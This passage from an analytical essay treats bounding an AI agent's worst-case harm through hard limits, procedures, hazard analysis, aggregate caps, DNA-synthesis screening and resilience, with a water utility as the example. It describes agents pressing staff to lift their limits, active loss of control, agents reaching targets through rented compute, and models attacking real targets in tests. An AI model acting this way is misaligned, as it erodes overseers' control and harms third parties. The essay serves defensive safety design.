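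In Phase 3, the team looks for a point that every route to an event must pass through. For badly treated water, that point is the treatment plant's outlet, because water with the wrong amount of chlorine has to leave through it no matter what the agent writes or whom it misleads. For stolen money, it is the utility's bank. A false announcement has no such point, because it can spread through a journalist or a customer who forwards it.

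The results of Phase 4 are mixed:

| What the agent does | Protection before the review | Protection after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a command to a pump | Hard limit: one-way link | Unchanged |
| Writes a PLC program that adds too much chlorine | Hard limit: small dosing pump | Unchanged |
| Writes a PLC program that adds too little chlorine | Procedure: engineer's review | Hard limit: separate sensor closes the outlet |
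| Files a laboratory's contamination warning as routine | None | Procedure: laboratory also phones the duty operator |
| Asks the accounts office to pay false invoices | Procedure: two signatures | Hard limit: bank refuses more than $50,000 a day |
| Deletes billing records | None: backups on the same server | Hard limit: offline copy |
| Sends out customers' records | None | Hard limit: the agent's account can't open them |
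| Sends customers a false notice about their water | None | Procedure: staff approve bulk email |
| Attacks another organisation over the internet | None | None |

Hard limits capped two of the nine events before the review and six after it. The chlorine rows show why the team has to consider each direction of failure separately. If the normal dose is 1.5 milligrams per litre and the pump can at most double it, customers get at most 3 milligrams per litre, below the American limit of 4. But limiting the pump's size doesn't prevent underdosing, because the pump can still stop. To cover that case, a chlorine sensor with its own relay, which the agent can't reprogram, closes the outlet when the level falls too low. If the water tower can then supply customers for 12 hours, staff have 20 hours to fix the fault before customers have been without water for eight.

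The bank's limit needs a similar check. At $50,000 a day, losses pass $200,000 on the fifth day, so somebody has to compare payments with deliveries at least every four days.

The unread laboratory warning differs because the agent causes harm by doing nothing. Dobbe, following Leveson, lists four types of control error: a missing action, a wrong action, a badly timed action, and one that lasts too long or stops too soon. Caps on an agent's actions do not prevent omissions, so the utility can only make sure that nothing urgent depends on the agent alone.

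### Nobody can list every harmful event

The nine events are the ones the team thought of. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers on testing AI agents and gives reasons why a longer meeting would not complete the list. Goals such as "act helpfully" only partly specify what the agent should do. The agent's behaviour depends on outside services and on how people respond, and it can drift as its memory grows and its developer updates the model. Researchers have paid little attention to drift. Of the 262 papers, 14 concentrate on whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time, compared with 105 on how it behaves.

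The best way to handle a general-purpose agent is to list unsafe states instead of the events that lead to them. Dobbe quotes Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that leads to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. An agent with 10 tools that takes 20 steps can use them in 10²⁰ different sequences, but a sensor only has to check whether the chlorine at the outlet is within its range, so it works even if no one foresaw the sequence.

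This reply is strong for water but weak for email, because nobody can define a safe range for what a town believes. The utility can instead list the agent's channels (its mailbox, programming environment and data feed) and remove or cap each one. That list is short but can be incomplete, as the password-reset links show. A cap of 50 messages a day limits the number of messages, which is only loosely related to the harm they do.

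### The path runs through other people's property

Suppose the assistant opens a free trial account with a cloud company and uses the rented computer to attack a hospital. The utility owns neither the computer nor the hospital, so it can't put limits on either. Dobbe argues more generally that designers rarely control all the conditions for an accident, so a safety analysis has to include institutions as well as equipment.

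The utility does control its own outgoing connections, so it can use a firewall administered by another company to limit the agent to a short list of websites. This would block access to the cloud account, but an assistant that can't search the web is much less useful, and the agent could still reach almost anyone by email. The utility also has little financial reason to accept the inconvenience, because the hospital would bear most of the loss. A law that made the utility liable would change that, but such a small company might be unable to pay for the damage.

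The hospital can also protect itself. Backup generators and offline patient records limit the damage from any attack, including one by an agent whose owner took no precautions.

### No physical quantity measures the harm

Software can do great harm by giving people wrong information. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after a risk classification system helped select them. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

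Engineers may miss such harms because they don't look like accidents. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) criticise the growing tendency to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They want the field to cover any harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and to judge each proposal by how much harm it would prevent.

A designer can often limit what people do with the information. The Dutch software could label a family as a risk, but officials had to demand the money. If the law had allowed only 100 new demands a month until an independent body had checked a sample, the error could have affected at most 100 families in the first month. This procedural limit would also have delayed the recovery of money from real fraudsters.

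Persuasion is harder to cap. The total harm from a set of messages is at most:

*number of recipients* × *greatest harm through any one recipient*

A mail server can limit how many messages an agent sends, but nobody knows how much harm each message could do. A false all-clear to the operator on duty at a water utility could do more damage than 10,000 misleading newsletters. The utility can reduce the harm per message only by limiting what each recipient can do, for instance with a sensor that closes the outlet even if the operator believes the water is safe.

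### People can lift the limit

Nobody can talk a relief valve into staying shut, but its owner can have it removed. An agent with email can ask for that, and can ask again. If each request has a 1% chance of success and the agent makes one a week, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is:

1 − 0.99⁵² = 41%

The utility can bring this back down to 1% by reviewing the agent's limits only once a year. A second approver helps if that person doesn't rely on the agent's account of why the limit is unnecessary.

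People may give up control of an agent without the agent persuading them to. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) describes a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's control over it, and passive loss, in which people stop exercising that control. For example, managers whose assistant has worked well for a year have a reason to stop checking its bulk emails. Dobbe reports a similar concern that laws requiring human oversight may lead to rubber-stamping and leave front-line staff blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

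The best reply is to choose limits that take time and physical work to remove. Someone can raise a software setting during a phone call, but replacing a small dosing pump with a larger one requires a purchase order, a delivery and a plumber. Any of the people involved may ask what the larger pump is for. The delay gives the utility weeks to notice a bad decision, although the limit can still be removed.

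### Many copies multiply a small cap

A cap of $1,000 looks safe for one agent. For *N* agents with a cap of *L* each, the worst case is:

*N* × *L* = 100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

If the agents failed independently, the total would almost never come close to this. For example, if one agent in 10,000 misused its whole budget, about ten would do so, and the loss would be about $10,000. But copies of one model can fail together, for instance after they all read the same misleading web page.

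A second cap on the total reduces the worst case without restricting individual agents much. If the agents spend an average of $20 each a month, their normal total is $2 million. A shared monthly cap of $3 million leaves room for a busy month and cuts the worst case by 97%. But 3,000 agents that each spent $1,000 would exhaust the shared cap and leave the others unable to pay for anything.

Someone also has to be able to add up the total. A company's bank can do this for that company's agents. If the 100,000 agents belong to 100,000 customers of different banks, perhaps only the model's developer or a payment network sees enough of them. A developer can pause every copy on its own servers, but not copies that people run from downloaded weights. Harms other than spending may have no common unit to add up, and methods for analysing groups of agents are immature. Barrett and colleagues exclude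 multi-agent systems from their analysis.

### Limits at the target: orders for synthetic DNA

A limit at the target works regardless of how many agents there are, who owns them or what persuaded them to act. The most developed example concerns synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a sequence to a company that builds the DNA, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. This technology helps researchers develop vaccines, but it could also help someone build a dangerous virus.

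An AI agent might help design a nucleic acid sequence or order it, but someone still has to make the molecule. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard synthesis as the main point for intercepting misuse. The supplier checks whether the requested sequence is linked to a dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. For the customer's agent, the supplier's refusal is like a bank's refusal of a payment, because the check runs on someone else's computer.

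Companies began screening voluntarily in the late 2000s. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three kinds of policy that now exist or are under discussion: voluntary guidance, conditions attached to public research funding, and mandatory regulation.

The United States has chosen to control DNA synthesis through conditions on research funding. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen all orders above a minimum length, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least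 eight years. New benchtop machines will have an interlock that blocks any job not authorised by a verified screening service, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the standards agency NIST will now verify the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. NTI adds that NIST will test the services with simulated attacks. This is an improvement, because an untested limit may not be enforced in practice, as Knight Capital's was not. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later administration can rewrite the policy.

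Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are not covered. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), whose signatories include life scientists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening. Major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation.

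Other countries' rules vary:

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Condition of federal research funding; bills pending for the whole market |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; ministers considering a law |
| European Union | Proposed law for all suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Mandatory screening in a bill that has stalled over genetic modification |
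| China | No national policy, although some large suppliers attest that they screen |

The British position comes from The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), and the others mainly from Mehta and Hopkins. An international standard has specified how to screen orders since 2024, but countries don't have to adopt it (*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). Market pressure may do more to spread screening. American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins estimate that screening requirements for that market could reach about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. That estimate applies better to a law covering the whole market than to the present policy.

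Experts quoted by 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, welcome the new US rules on synthetic DNA but say that they don't cover machines already in use and that organisms can be altered without building DNA from scratch. AI design tools may also produce harmful sequences that screening against a list of known dangers would miss. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind watermark that lets suppliers identify proteins designed by AI. This could help with tools that apply the watermark, but a malicious designer has an incentive to use a tool that doesn't.

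Screening therefore makes misuse less likely but does not yet bound the worst case, which depends on the least careful supplier. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting that goal could still leave some careless suppliers. One advantage of screening over most software defences is that a failed attempt can leave a record of the customer's name and lead to a report to the authorities, so an attacker can't keep trying without risk.

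### Making society more resilient

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, one of the experts 王 quotes, considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They urge institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that many approaches to AI risk focus on changing what models can do and who can use them, and that society also needs to adapt to models already available.

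Resilience lowers the harm *h(a)* in the worst-case bound for many actions at once, including actions that nobody listed. This is its main advantage over an interlock, which blocks only the action it was built for. A reserve of bottled water, for example, helps a town whether an agent, a storm or a broken pipe cut off the supply. But a reserve that lasts three days does not cap the harm from a month-long outage, and no reserve can make a disclosed medical record private again.

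The resilience argument is also more persuasive if change is slow enough for institutions to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor found in an earlier essay that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, because complex models are hard to test for every situation. But Pendleton and colleagues think that critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. Both could be right about the water utility. Its engineers might spend years testing an AI that controls the chlorine, while its office staff install an email assistant in a week and let it write the PLC's code.

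### Leveson's objection to relying on barriers

Leveson regards safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers, regulators and users, that reliable parts alone cannot establish. Dobbe's first lesson from her work is that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". People can get hurt even when every barrier works as designed. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, the company emphasised that drivers must stay attentive. American investigators found that the car's design had let the driver rely too much on the automation and disengage for long periods.

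This objection doesn't rule out relief valves. Dobbe says that designers can build constraints into the physical system as well as into rules and working culture, and objects to engineers installing a barrier and doing nothing more. Dobbe gives four conditions that anyone controlling a process has to meet: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to affect the process, the ability to observe it, and an adequate model of how it works. The utility's engineer meets the first two when reviewing the agent's PLC code, but may fail the third by relying on the agent's tests, and the fourth if the code is too complicated to follow. Adding a second reviewer with the same tests would not fix either problem.

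Barrett and colleagues turn this view into a procedure for AI using STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The analyst then identifies control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and works out how each could occur. Barrett and colleagues add prompts about AI for each part of the diagram, and demonstrate them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They say control is lost when a system leaves the limits that keep it safe, which can happen even if each AI operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

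For the water utility, this analysis would probably find the unread laboratory warning sooner than a search for ways to attack the plant would, because the diagram would show a safety message passing through a single inbox. But it doesn't produce a figure for the worst case, so it can't replace the calculation of how much chlorine a pump can add. Besides multiple agents, Barrett and colleagues also leave out AI that improves itself, systems with no single controller, and control shared between people and AI. They call it an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

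### Proving that an agent is safe

Some researchers want mathematical proof instead of engineering judgement. Barrett and colleagues cite Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) and Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) as arguing that people need provably safe AI to avoid losing control. Dalrymple and colleagues' version has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

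Such a proof would cover every action in the model, including sequences that no tester would try. Writing it is becoming less of an obstacle, since AI systems can now produce very long proofs that a computer checks. Building the world model is harder. Engineers have good equations for chlorine in a pipe, but none for how an operator will respond to an urgent email. If the model leaves out the password-reset links, the proof doesn't cover them, so an incomplete model has the same problem as the incomplete list.

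Proofs look more useful for the limits than for the agent. The utility could ask for a proof that the firewall never forwards a message to an unapproved address, or that the PLC rejects every setpoint outside a fixed range. Both are small programs with precise specifications. The proof rules out programming errors, but somebody still has to keep the agent from replacing the program.

### Will a capable enough agent find another path?

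The most pessimistic position is that no list of limits will hold against an agent much more intelligent than its designers. Barrett and colleagues cite Aguirre (2025) for the concern that people could not understand such a system well enough or intervene effectively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of this view, has long compared the situation to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves.

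Current agents give the argument some support because they already take paths that nobody assigned to them. For example, some models attacked real targets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, though they were not generally more intelligent than their designers.

Chess players start with equal pieces, but designers choose what an agent has to work with, and even a perfect player can't win with only a king. An agent that can only set a valve between two stops can't push the flow beyond what those stops allow, however clever it is. Each general-purpose tool makes the comparison with chess more apt. With email, the water utility's assistant can ask almost anyone for help, including people who could move the stops by hand.

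The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether agents can be useful without such tools. An assistant without email, internet access or any way to get its code run would be easy to bound, but few offices would pay for it. If an agent has all three, the utility can still work out the most chlorine the agent can add and the most money it can take from the bank in a day. The utility can't work out *B* for everything the agent might do, and should record that figure as unknown instead of leaving it out.
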